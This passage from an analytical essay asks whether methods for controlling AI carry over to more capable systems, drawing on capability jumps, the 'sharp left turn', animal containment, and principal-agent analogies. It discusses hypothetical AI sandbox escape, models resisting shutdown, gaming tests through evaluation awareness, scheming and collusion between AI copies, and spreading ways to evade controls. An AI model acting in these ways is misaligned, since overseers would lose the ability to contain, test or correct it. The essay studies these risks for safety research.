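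Other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show a much smaller difference. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber abilities, found that average success on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. In a separate set of challenges on real software and hardware, success on the "hard" ones rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any of the "elite" ones. Depending on the test, the same improvement looks like a leap from nothing to everything, a rough doubling, or no progress at all. The leap appears when a test is too hard for the weaker model but not for the stronger one. A developer who relies on a single barrier is in a similar position, because all that matters is whether the next model can get past it.

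### Emergent abilities and the choice of measure

Researchers have argued about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The following year, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests.

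Shah and colleagues review the dispute over whether abilities emerge suddenly. Schaeffer's group found that most apparent cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, were measured with multiple-choice accuracy or exact match. Exact match gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. If an answer has 20 symbols and the model gets each one right with probability p, its score is about p^20, which can rise steeply even when p rises steadily. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct the model's answer, gives credit for partial success. With measures like this, progress looked smoother and more predictable, even on individual tasks.

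Later work mostly supported the view that capabilities improve smoothly. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a smooth curve can look like a jump when researchers have only about five models spread over an enormous range of computing power. They accurately predicted the abilities that Wei's group had called emergent. David Owen found that average scores on collections of tasks could be forecast to within 20 percentage points for a tenfold increase in computing power, though individual tasks were often harder to forecast. Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step and found only a few. One of these, GPT-3 on arithmetic word problems, followed a more than tenfold increase in computing power, which developers rarely make in a single step.

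Both sides of this dispute can be right, because they measure the same progress differently. The transfer argument depends on which measure matters for control, and for containment it is usually the all-or-nothing one. A system that completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to escape a sandbox is still contained, and most of the harm comes with the twentieth. Shah and colleagues similarly concede that people often care about the all-or-nothing measure in the end. They add that choosing a smooth measure after a jump has occurred may be hindsight.

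The smooth measure is still useful as a warning if people know how it relates to the abrupt one. In The Last Ones, AISI knew the 32 steps, so a rising average could show that models were getting closer before any of them finished. In Zero Energy, AISI had planted no route and presumably had no such list to count against, and its forecast was badly wrong. A sandbox with an undiscovered weakness is more like Zero Energy, because its developers don't know how many steps escape takes or how many of them the current model can already do.

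The right measure of oversight depends on how much harm a missed error can do. If a reviewer checks thousands of routine changes to a program and each missed error does a little damage, the total damage rises with the share of errors missed, which may well grow gradually. If a single missed action could be catastrophic, the right measure is the chance of missing at least one, which can rise steeply even while the reviewer's average performance barely changes. The premise of small losses is therefore much more plausible for everyday errors than for the failures that most worry safety researchers.

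### The case for approximate continuity

Shah and colleagues give the most careful defence of gradualness when they argue for their assumption of approximate continuity. They accept sudden improvements if none takes a model from completely incapable of a task to reliably capable of it, if they are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and if each is confined to a narrow ability.

One argument for expecting gradual gains comes from the history of technology. When thousands of people work to improve something, the work divides into many smaller problems, so a breakthrough on one of them seldom improves the whole by much. Katja Grace and colleagues searched the historical record and found several jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. But these were rare, and Grace concluded that one in AI was fairly unlikely.

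The counterargument that Shah and colleagues find most compelling is that many abilities might arrive together once reasoning reaches some level of coherence. They give the small real example of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering and starts to help only in models above a certain size. But average performance with the technique improves smoothly as models grow, and the threshold is just the point where it overtakes answering directly. They conclude that such thresholds will probably have little effect on general capability. They worry more about one exception, in which outsiders discover a technique that greatly improves models already in public use. This could give many people access to abilities that no one had tested for safety.

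All of this supports a claim about capability, but much less of it applies to control. On Zero Energy, the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was the kind of jump that Shah and colleagues hope to avoid, from complete failure to complete reliability. They could fairly answer that this was only one task, and that AISI did not compare the computing power and research behind the two models. They also argue that a model which improves at only one thing will be held back by its other weaknesses. That argument is more reassuring about complicated plans in the outside world than about a software barrier, where finding security flaws may be the only ability that matters.

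Kulveit explains that continuous progress would produce systems in between the weak and the dangerous, such as one that has begun to deceive its developers but does it badly. Developers who regularly test for deception would catch that system, learn from it and try again, and they could slow down or stop if the results began to worsen quickly. If progress came in true jumps, they might not get that chance. Kulveit also warns that "continuity does not imply safety". Even if every individual system is well aligned, people could end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

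In the comments on the essay, a critic imagines a new kind of system that goes from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours. The critic doubts that it would help anyone for this progress to be continuous. Kulveit replies that whoever runs the training can still halt it, and may be watching closely because of an earlier, smaller disaster. Another commenter suggests that continuity stops mattering once change is too fast for people to notice and respond.

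Kulveit's in-between systems also help only if somebody builds and tests one at the right level. In the twenty-step example, if success per step rose by 0.02 with each new model, about seven models would fall between 0.65 and 0.80, and developers could watch the chance of a breach in 100 attempts grow from 2% to 69%. If the next model after 0.65 was already at 0.80, developers would not see the levels in between.

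A further objection is that, however gradual progress is, there may come a day when a system could, for the first time, do irreversible harm to everyone. The system released the day before might be almost identical, but it would not have had that option, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of how its successor would behave. Kulveit's answer is to aim for a world in which society's defences grow alongside AI, so that no single system ever has that option. His critic doubts this would work, because defences against cyberattacks, engineered plagues and many other threats would nearly all have to be ready in time.

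### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about AI, expects a sharper break. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicts that an AI system will at some point become able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, well enough to threaten the whole world. He expects that its alignment will not carry over along with its abilities, and calls this the "sharp left turn".

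His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors whose hunger and sexual desire led them to leave more descendants, although they did not understand reproduction as a goal. When humans became intelligent enough to understand that goal, they did not adopt it, but kept the same desires and invented contraception.

Soares argues that almost any training pushes a system towards general competence, because very different tasks all teach the same lessons about accurate and effective thinking. Nothing comparable, he says, pulls its goals towards the ones its developers want. He imagines a company that concludes alignment was easy because its models follow instructions, accept being shut down in games and answer moral questions well. After a sharp jump in capability, the models try to avoid being shut down.

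Such a change would affect containment and oversight as well as alignment. A system's chance of breaking out of a sandbox is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a system would succeed in 80% of attempts but tried in only one run out of a thousand, it would break out in 0.08% of runs. If it began trying in one run out of ten, it would break out in 8% of runs without becoming any more capable. OpenAI's long-running model was a mild example, since it often kept trying where earlier models had stopped. A sandbox can therefore go a long time without a breakout mainly because no system inside has tried to escape.

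Soares also uses evolution to argue that progress can jump suddenly. Natural selection was a continuous process, yet it produced a species whose machines far outdo other animals in flying speed, altitude and the weight they can carry. He lists several replies from critics, including that natural selection was not an intelligent designer, that humans may not have been so far above the evolutionary trend, and that the human advantage may have come from culture, which AI systems cannot invent a second time. He chooses not to argue the point further. His example shows that a steady process can have abrupt results, but not that training an AI system will resemble evolution, since developers can test the system during training and change how they train it.

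Some critics go further and argue that alignment generalises farther than capabilities do. One reason is that recognising a good outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, so a system might understand what people want in a new situation before it could do much there. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous AI systems will be and how much people will supervise them. The review tries to reconcile the two positions, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

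Soares's prediction is hard to test in advance. He says that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, and he admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he does not specify the levels. It seems reasonable to treat the sharp left turn as a serious possibility supported mainly by one analogy. Even without one, a small gain in capability can cause a large loss of control. In the twenty-step example, the system's aims never change and its abilities improve smoothly, but the barrier goes from fairly safe to probably broken when success per step rises from 0.7 to 0.8.

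## What human control of animals shows

The third premise of the transfer argument is that people already control creatures whose abilities differ greatly from their own. Animals are the usual example, but writers draw opposite conclusions from them. Some argue that control is possible across a large difference in intelligence, because humans keep tigers in zoos and dogs on leads. Others argue that since no animal controls humans, humans could not control a machine as far above them as they are above animals.

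Both arguments start from something roughly true, and in both the more intelligent party is in charge. A zoo therefore seems to be a precedent for controlling AI systems that are less capable than people. Anyone who wants to extend that precedent to a superintelligence has to show that zoos work for some reason other than the keepers' intelligence, such as the thickness of the walls. The pessimist has to show that humans are in charge because of their intelligence, and that a less intelligent party could not compensate by preparing in advance.

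### The gorilla problem and the fable of the sparrows

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the pessimistic argument its best-known name, the "gorilla problem", in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In passages quoted in a review from the Cato Institute, a think tank, he says that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have only as much of a future as humans allow them. The problem is whether humans can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes the same comparison but adds that people have one advantage, because "we get to make the first move".

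Russell's question is about control, which a species can lose without dying out. The number of mountain gorillas has risen since the 1980s to more than a thousand, largely because people protect them. The gorillas had no say in this and could not stop people from ending that protection. Their prospects depend on what humans want, so the nearest equivalent for AI is alignment, which concerns an AI system's goals.

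The comparison is weaker as a prediction. The gorillas' ancestors did not design humans, test early versions of them or keep any means of stopping them. Their fate shows what can happen to a species that takes no precautions, but it is little evidence of what would happen to one that does. Russell himself thinks the problem may be solvable. He proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to let people switch them off.

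Bostrom's other animal story is about precautions. In *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (2014), a flock imagines how useful an owl would be for building nests, looking after the old and the young, and watching for the neighbourhood cat. Pastus, the elder bird, proposes sending scouts to find an owlet or an egg. A sparrow called Scronkfinkle objects that they should first learn how to tame owls. Pastus answers that taming an owl sounds very difficult, so they should start by finding an egg, and the flock flies off to look. The two or three sparrows who stay behind to work on taming soon find that it is as hard as Pastus said, especially without an owl to practise on. The story ends before anyone learns whether the flock has found an egg.

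The fable is a warning about doing things in the wrong order, and it leaves open whether sparrows could ever tame an owl. Pastus also has a fair point, since it is hard to learn to control something that does not exist yet. Someone who believes that control methods carry over step by step might cite his remark about the crow chick and suggest that the sparrows practise on a crow first. Whether that would help depends on how much taming a crow has in common with taming an owl.

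The fable is about acquiring a powerful helper whose appetites are already fixed, and intelligence hardly matters in it. An owl is dangerous to sparrows because it is strong and eats small birds, and it may well be less clever than a crow.

### How people control animals

People control animals in four main ways. First, they build barriers that rely on something the species cannot do. Zoos have often kept gorillas behind water-filled moats because gorillas generally do not swim. A cattle grid, a set of bars over a ditch in the road, stops cows because their hooves slip between the bars, but a person can walk across. Second, people take away an animal's means of doing harm or escaping, by removing a bull's horns or clipping a duck's flight feathers. Third, they use food to reward the behaviour they want. Zookeepers have taught apes this way to hold out an arm for a blood sample. Fourth, they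 breed from the calmest animals so that later generations are easier to handle.

A moat around an enclosure is a form of containment, and clipping a bird's feathers resembles what Bostrom calls stunting. Training and breeding are closer to alignment because they change what the animal is inclined to do.

Reward training has the same weakness as the reward button in Christiano's example. At a marine research institute in Mississippi, trainers gave dolphins a fish for each piece of litter they brought from the pool. A dolphin named Kelly began keeping paper under a rock and tearing off one small piece at a time, since a small piece earned the same fish as a large one. The trainers wanted a clean pool, but they were rewarding the number of pieces delivered. Kelly's trick was harmless, and the trainers could see what she was doing.

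All four methods rely on people knowing far more about the animal than it knows about them. People also have fences, vehicles, tranquilliser darts and guns to use when a method fails. Even so, control is often incomplete. In 1901, Western Australia began building a long fence to keep rabbits out, but rabbits got past it before it was finished. Rabbits are far less intelligent than the people who built the fence, but they were numerous and bred quickly.

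### Escapes from zoos and aquariums

In 1968, keepers at the zoo in Omaha, Nebraska, repeatedly found an orangutan named Fu Manchu outside his enclosure. The head keeper blamed his staff for leaving a door unlocked. The keepers eventually discovered that Fu Manchu was opening it himself with a piece of wire, which he hid in his mouth between escapes. They had noticed the escapes at once but misunderstood the cause, so their first remedy, being more careful with the locks, could not have worked.

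The San Diego Zoo had similar trouble with an orangutan named Ken Allen, who got out three times in the summer of 1985 and wandered around looking at the other animals. The zoo raised the enclosure's walls. Keepers also dressed as tourists to see how he escaped, though he reportedly recognised them. Eventually the zoo hired rock climbers to find handholds, which it then removed.

Hiring the climbers was sensible because they could plan at least as well as the orangutan and find most of the routes it could. Developers can test containment the same way for an AI system that is no better than their best testers at finding weaknesses. A system that is better may find a weakness the testers missed, so a test that finds none is less evidence that the containment will hold.

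An octopus named Inky escaped from the National Aquarium of New Zealand in early 2016, after someone apparently left the lid of his tank slightly open. Staff concluded that he had crossed the floor and gone down a drainpipe to the sea. The design of the tank was adequate, but it depended on people closing the lid every time. Staff discovered the mistake too late to get him back.

These stories show that an animal can get past a barrier even when it is much less intelligent than the people who built it. They can't be used to estimate how often enclosures fail, because people retell the entertaining escapes and rarely write about the animals that didn't escape.

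### Cockatoos and bin lids in Sydney

A contest between parrots and householders in Australia provides much better evidence. Sulphur-crested cockatoos in southern Sydney have learned to lift the lids of household rubbish bins and eat the food inside. Klump, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Innovation and geographic spread of a complex foraging culture*, asked residents in 2018 and 2019 whether, where and when they had seen this. They received 1,396 reports from 478 suburbs. Birds were opening bins in only three suburbs before 2018, but in 44 by late 2019.

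Klump and colleagues tested whether the cockatoos were copying each other by examining the order in which suburbs were affected. If they were, new cases should mostly appear within flying distance of places where the habit was established. The reports fitted this pattern very well, and in the best statistical model, social learning accounted for the habit in about 94% of the affected suburbs. The habit also appears to have been invented separately in the far north of the city.

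The researchers then marked 486 birds with paint at three sites and filmed birds opening bins 160 times. Opening a bin took five stages. Birds had their own styles, which differed more the farther apart the sites were. At one site, where the team had marked more than 90% of the birds, nine of 114 identifiable cockatoos could open a bin and another 27 had tried and failed.

Neither the lids nor the birds' natural intelligence had changed noticeably in those two years. A barrier that had worked almost everywhere failed across much of southern Sydney because a few birds found a way to open it and others copied them. Control can therefore weaken as knowledge spreads, even without a rise in capability. Because so few birds could open the lids, a test could also easily miss the danger. If someone had tested the lid on ten of those 114 birds, chosen at random, there would have been about a 42% chance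 that none could open it.

The same lid still keeps out the white ibis, another bird that raids Sydney's rubbish. John Martin, one of the researchers, explains in Australian Geographic's *Cockatoos are teaching each other how to open bins* that ibises lack the combination of foot and beak needed to open it. A barrier built for one species will therefore fail against a cleverer one only if the cleverer one has the means to get past it. A moat could hold a highly intelligent animal that could neither swim nor build anything. But intelligence also helps an animal acquire means it was not born with, as Fu Manchu did with his wire and as a human prisoner could do by laying a plank across the gorillas' moat.

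Klump's team studied the householders in a second paper, published in *Current Biology* in 2022. The Conversation's *An arms race over food waste*, written by members of the team, says they documented 50 methods of protecting a bin. Cockatoos could push off a brick that was too light. Ropes and sticks that blocked the lid had mixed results, while weights bolted to the lid and purpose-made locks seemed to work. Rubber snakes were unpopular, perhaps because they didn't work.

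Residents also learned from one another. Scientific American's *Cockatoos Work to Outsmart Humans in Escalating Garbage Bin Wars* reports that homes close together tended to use similar protection. Most of the residents surveyed had learned their method from other people, and 60% of those had learned it from neighbours. Residents most often changed methods because the cockatoos had defeated the old one. One resident, quoted in Cosmos' *Cockatoos teach each other to open bins*, stopped using bricks after the birds learned to remove them, then heard from neighbours across the highway about attaching sticks, which worked.

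This looks like an arms race, but the evidence that the birds learn to beat the defences is incomplete. Lucy Aplin, the senior researcher, called it "indirect" and said the team still had to show how the birds learn to beat each one. According to The Conversation's article, the team had also yet to measure how well the different methods work.

Max Planck Society's *Battle of the bins* (2022) explains that householders can't seal their bins against cockatoos, because the lid has to fall open when a truck tips the bin over. Developers of a useful AI system face the same problem, because its containment has to leave an opening for its answers.

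Locks are the best candidate for a lasting solution. In Live Science's *Tenacious 'trash parrots' locked in escalating 'arms race' with humans Down Under*, Klump said locks appeared able to keep the birds out permanently, though she considered the outcome of the overall contest uncertain. Martin was more cautious. While one council was trying out locks, he told The New Daily (2023) that people do not always use them, that they can malfunction, and that the birds might one day learn to open them.

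People notice these failures because rubbish is all over the street the next morning. The birds make no effort to hide what they have done, and each failure does little harm, so a householder can keep trying new methods. Even so, solutions come slowly. Swart reports in *Wollongong council to use 'bin springs' to stop clever cockies* that a council proposed fitting springs to bins more than a decade after the raids became known. A residents' representative complained that the council had spent ten years on trials of locks. Prevention may be easier at the start. *Contact tracing of cockatoos reveals spread of foraging culture*, by Major, Klump and colleagues, advises householders to chase off the first badly behaved cockatoo before the rest of the flock can learn from it.

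Cockatoos have since learned to drink from public fountains, which nobody was trying to prevent. The council would not have known from its experience with bins that it should protect the fountains. *Emergence of a novel drinking innovation in an urban population* describes birds in western Sydney that turn the fountains' handles. Only 41% of the observed attempts succeeded, but over 44 days at one fountain, 46% of the marked birds succeeded at least once.

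### Breeding tame foxes

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia that changed foxes through breeding rather than changing their cages. He started with 130 foxes, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. As his colleague Lyudmila Trut described in *American Scientist* in 1999, an experimenter offered each pup food while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test monthly until the pup was six or seven months old. The least friendly pups fled or bit, while the friendliest wagged their tails and whined for attention. The researchers let only the friendliest breed, usually no more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. They did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change would come from breeding.

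By the tenth generation, 18% of pups were in the tamest class, which the researchers called the "domesticated elite". These pups sought out human company and licked the experimenters like dogs. After 40 years, when Trut wrote, the share was 70 to 80%. She reports that some tame foxes escaped from the farm for days at a time and all came back, though she thought they probably could not have survived in the wild. The researchers also bred a separate line for aggression, whose foxes attacked the front of the cage when people approached. Foxes from the two lines could pose very different risks in identical cages.

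Critics have questioned what the experiment shows about domestication. In 2020, Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century, so Belyaev did not start with wild animals. Some of the traits that made the experiment famous, such as spotted coats, existed before it began, which undermines the claim that breeding for tameness produced them. But Lord and colleagues accept that selection made the foxes much friendlier.

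A changed disposition can make up for a difference in power that no practical barrier would remove, which is the most encouraging finding in the animal record for people who hope to align AI systems. For example, people work beside horses every day, even though a horse could easily kill its rider.

Belyaev's fox experiment gives less support to the idea that selecting for tameness would keep working as capability rises. His team did not try to make the foxes more intelligent while making them tame, and the foxes never came close to matching the people who bred them. The test also measured almost exactly what the breeders wanted, friendly behaviour towards a person at the cage. A fox could not have known that its response would decide whether it had pups. An AI system that recognises when people are testing it, an ability called evaluation awareness, might behave well for the test while its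 aims stayed the same.

### Whether the smarter species wins

The pessimistic argument depends on the generalisation that more intelligent species dominate less intelligent ones. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a short essay whose author admits to being no expert, points out that humans and chimpanzees are only one example. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the lions and leopards they live alongside, but they don't control these cats or reshape the landscape to keep them out, and the cats quite often kill them. The author knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in a place controls it.

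Several commenters on the essay explain why humans are an exception by pointing to accumulated culture, the inherited knowledge and tools that Narayanan and Kapoor also stress. One recommends *The Secret of Our Success*, in which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that the decisive human ability is learning from others, and that chimpanzees beat people on some measures of raw mental ability, such as working memory. European explorers stranded in unfamiliar country often died unless local people taught them how to live there. Small, isolated populations have lost technologies their ancestors had, including boats. Another commenter quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that the technologies that made humans more powerful than chimpanzees accumulated only in the last few thousand years.

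Chapman's timing may be too neat. Another participant replies that early humans already relied on cooking and other ways of preparing food that they had to learn from each other. Intelligence also matters, since a species needs certain mental abilities to accumulate culture. But the lions and leopards are still counterexamples to the simple generalisation, because a moderate advantage in intelligence, without weapons or organisation, does not even keep an animal safe.

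Humans gained power over chimpanzees without being better than them at everything, so an AI system with some lasting weaknesses could still be dangerous. Critics who reject a single scale of intelligence sometimes also say that no species is simply smarter than another. Russell gives a good reply in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He says that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but that this is "cold comfort" to animals that survive only because people let them.

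A different objection comes from game theory. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price showed in 1973 why animals competing for food or mates often stop short of a fight to the death. In one version of their model, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly removes the steering wheel can beat a cleverer opponent, whose best response is then to swerve. Greater intelligence is little help against an opponent who has credibly ruled out backing down. The tactic works only if the cleverer side cannot disable the other car beforehand, and people can seldom be sure of that with a system that understands their equipment better than they do.

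The cultural explanation can be good or bad news about AI. One commenter on the essay treats culture, as others treat language, as a step that can happen only once, so machines would have only an advantage in speed. Others reply that AI systems start with far more of humanity's written knowledge than any person could read. The essay's author thinks it is an open question whether there will be another divide like the one between humans and chimpanzees. That seems right on this evidence, so comparisons with animals can't support a confident prediction of either disaster or safety.

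### How AI systems differ from animals

AI developers have some advantages over people who control animals. They build the system themselves, choosing its training data, its tools and the tasks it practises. They can save a copy, run it repeatedly from the same starting point, examine its internal calculations, and return to an earlier version if a change makes it worse. Belyaev had to wait a year for each generation of foxes and could judge them only from the outside.

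AI systems also have no ancestors that survived by fighting for food and mates. *The Selfish Machine* argues that intelligent aliens, or whoever designed them, would almost certainly have come from natural selection, and might therefore share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for dominance. A system that people trained may not have these vices. Russell quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who says there is no reason for AI to have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build it in. Russell answers that AI doesn't need the instinct, because a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, which would prevent it from achieving that goal.

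Other differences make AI systems harder to control than animals, and these are at least as important. Developers can examine a model's internal calculations but cannot yet interpret most of them. The cockatoos took about two years to spread their trick from three suburbs to 44, and each bird had to learn it by watching and practising. An AI system could pass a working method for evading controls to thousands of copies almost immediately, leaving no time to stop the first system that used it.

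An AI system can also talk to the people who oversee it, and it may have read what they have written. Sydney's householders could discuss locks and bricks online without the cockatoos finding out, but researchers publish their ideas for containing and testing AI systems on the same internet that supplies much of the text for training later ones. Zoo cages are not designed to hold animals that can read the keepers' manual, research the locks or ask a guard for help, so containing AI systems may require very different methods.

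## When the less capable party controls the more capable one

Unlike the animals people keep, a superhuman AI system would be more intelligent than the people in charge of it. The most relevant precedents are therefore cases in which a less capable party controls a more capable one. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks such cases are very rare, and said in an interview with Lazarus in The Spectator that the only one he knew of was a baby controlling its mother.

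Hinton also brought up Covid, but rejected it as an example because the virus makes no decisions about what should happen. "It's not in charge," he said. His distinction is useful because many weak things can harm or disrupt a stronger one without controlling it. A weaker party has control only if it can steer the stronger one's behaviour towards its own ends.

### A mother and her baby

Hinton explained that "the mother is wired so that she can't stand the baby crying", and that she also cares about its welfare. He added that the difference in intelligence between mother and baby is smaller than the one he expects between people and AI, so he already treated the example as a limited precedent.

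Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that smart AI systems will quickly try to stay alive and gain more control, so developers should make them care about people instead of trying to dominate them (Fortune, 2025). A year later, he said he did not believe people could keep control by "just outthinking them so they can't escape" (Egan, *Godfather of AI*, 2026).

In October 2026, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, Hinton responded to the objection that a superintelligence able to rewrite its own code could delete its concern for people. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he said that a mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, but would not want to lose the instinct that keeps her awake, because she knows the baby would suffer. An AI system that cared about people would have the same reason to go on caring. This only helps if developers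 can create the concern in the first place, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that nobody has a reliable method for doing so. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that Hinton, at a talk in Toronto, called his idea "the best I can do here, so far".

A baby's control over its mother is also very narrow. She will have it vaccinated even if it screams, because she acts on her own judgment of what is good for it. The baby cannot check her decisions, correct them or replace her. The example is therefore a precedent for alignment but offers little support for containment or oversight.

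Even as a precedent for alignment, parental care has a weakness, because parents respond to signals that usually come from their own young but that another animal can produce. A reed warbler will keep feeding a cuckoo chick that has grown much bigger than the warbler itself. In 1998, Nicholas Davies and colleagues found that the chick's rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood of warblers. An AI system trained to respond to signs of human wellbeing might likewise end up pursuing those signs instead of wellbeing itself.

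### A parasite that changes rodents' behaviour

*Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, can reproduce sexually only in cats, so it benefits when a cat eats an infected rodent. In 2000, Manuel Berdoy and colleagues put rats in pens where different corners smelled of cat, rabbit, the rat itself or nothing in particular. Healthy rats avoided the corner that smelled of cat, but infected rats did not, and some seemed to prefer it. The parasite, which has no brain, had apparently changed the rats' behaviour to its own advantage.

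The evidence that infection changes rodents' behaviour is fairly good, but the evidence for precise manipulation is weaker. Madlaina Boillat and colleagues reported in 2020 that infected mice became less anxious and more exploratory in general, and lost their fear of other predators as well as cats. The changes were larger in mice with more brain inflammation, so they may be partly a side effect of illness. It is also unclear whether cats in the wild catch infected rodents more often.

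If this is control, it works through a narrow mechanism that evolved to work on particular hosts. The parasite could not make a rat do anything new. Still, the case shows that greater intelligence does not protect a party from interference it cannot detect or undo. Developers have some similar access because they can directly alter a model's internal workings.

### Courts, boards and regulators

People regularly hold experts to account without sharing their expertise. A judge and jury can decide a patient's lawsuit against a surgeon even though they could not perform the operation and may barely follow a description of it. Each side calls other surgeons as witnesses, who can point out mistakes the court would miss. If the patient wins, the state can make the surgeon or an insurer pay. The court can rely on the witnesses for medical knowledge and on the state for physical force.

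Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, treats control as a right. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) quotes a definition in which the agent acts "subject to the principal's right of control", where the principal is the person the agent acts for. But a right has little effect if the people needed to enforce it refuse. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

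Hinton used a different corporate example at Starmus when he warned of a "Volkswagen effect", in which AI systems could recognize that they are being tested and use that knowledge to pass. Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. The company's engineers knew far more about the engines than the regulators did, and the deception lasted for years. It came to light after researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from some of the cars on ordinary roads. Regulators then pressed the company until it confessed in 2015.

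The regulators regained control because outside experts could collect evidence that Volkswagen had not prepared for, and because governments could fine the company and stop it selling cars. The regulators also had time, because the extra pollution, though harmful, did not weaken their power to act once they knew.

### States and corporations

Bowkis (2025) disputes Hinton's claim in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* by pointing to states and large corporations. These combine many people's knowledge and skills, achieve things no individual could, and can do enormous damage. Yet people have mostly managed, if imperfectly, to direct them to human benefit. Bowkis admits that this has worked only because a few individuals could get a similarly powerful organisation to apply rewards and penalties. For example, governments impose sanctions on other governments, and the European Union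 passes laws that bind social media companies.

Most of the restraint on powerful organisations in these cases therefore comes from other powerful organisations. Bowkis suggests using AI systems against each other in the same way, for instance by having two of them debate in front of a human judge. But the people inside an organisation also restrain it, because they have to eat, can refuse orders, and sometimes leak documents to journalists. A group of AI systems would lack that internal check, and they might find it easier to cooperate with each other than with the people who set them against each other.

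*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025), a set of letters to The Guardian, also answered Hinton. Burt's letter discussed slavery and political oppression. Slaveholders and dictators have controlled many people cleverer than themselves, but they relied on weapons, organisation and laws, and the people they oppressed were no more capable as a group than the oppressors. These cases show that a difference in power can matter more than a difference in intelligence, but the intelligence gap was small.

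### The eight-year-old heir

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines a case with a much larger gap. An eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the fortune and make the decisions a parent would make. The child can judge candidates only by whatever interview or work trial they can devise, without résumés or references.

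Cotra divides the applicants into three types. Saints sincerely want to look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants do whatever pleases the child now or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Schemers want the company for their own purposes. If the child asks for a plan, a bad one may sound as convincing as a good one. If the child chooses the adult whose decisions most resemble the child's own, the company will be run either the way an eight-year-old would run it or by someone who only pretended to agree. Giving each applicant a trial period in charge doesn't help either, because Sycophants and Schemers will both make sure their trials go well.

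Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are Saints. If all 100 pass the child's test, a randomly chosen one still has only a 20% chance of being a Saint. If the test rejected half of the other 80, the chance would rise to 20 in 60, or 33%. A longer or harder test helps only if the other applicants are more likely to fail it than the Saints are.

The child stands for people training an AI system whose inner workings they can't read, and the hiring process stands for training. Cotra doesn't treat the analogy as proof. She reports that optimists think training may easily find Saints, or may produce systems with no long-term goals. Optimists also think people could reward AI systems for reporting each other's misconduct, while pessimists expect Schemers to side with each other once they are collectively stronger than people.

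A real heir would have a court-appointed guardian, auditors and a bank that asks questions. Cotra's story leaves these safeguards out, which shows how much an heir relies on them. How fairly the story represents AI development depends on whether people will have equivalent safeguards that still work when AI systems are far more capable than the people overseeing them.

### What economists know about better-informed agents

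In the principal-agent problem, which economists have studied in great detail, a principal delegates work to an agent who has different interests and who knows or does things the principal cannot see. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies this to AI and defines "agency loss" as the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does. Agents may also earn "agency rents", which are gains beyond what would compensate them for the work.

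A small example shows where rents come from. An owner hires a manager for a project. Hard work costs the manager effort worth $6,000 and raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%. The owner sees only whether the project succeeds, and can pay a bonus for success but cannot impose a fine for failure. If the bonus is *b* thousand dollars, the manager will work hard only if

0.8*b* − 6 ≥ 0.5*b*, which means *b* ≥ 20.

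At the minimum bonus of $20,000, a hard-working manager expects to receive $16,000 for effort worth $6,000. The extra $10,000 is the agency rent. If hard work raised the chance of success only from 70% to 80%, the minimum bonus would be $60,000 and the rent $42,000. The rent is higher because success is weaker evidence that the manager worked hard.

This calculation does not include the manager's intelligence, because the model assumes that the manager chooses perfectly. The economist Robin Hanson emphasizes this in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a response to Paul Christiano. Christiano had warned that AI might increasingly steer society toward goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing complaints to the police instead of reducing crime, until people could no longer correct its course. Hanson replies that economists usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest rents.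 He expects losses from delegation to grow roughly in line with the benefits, leaving people better off overall. He imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, and doubts that cleverer advisers would make the child worse off.

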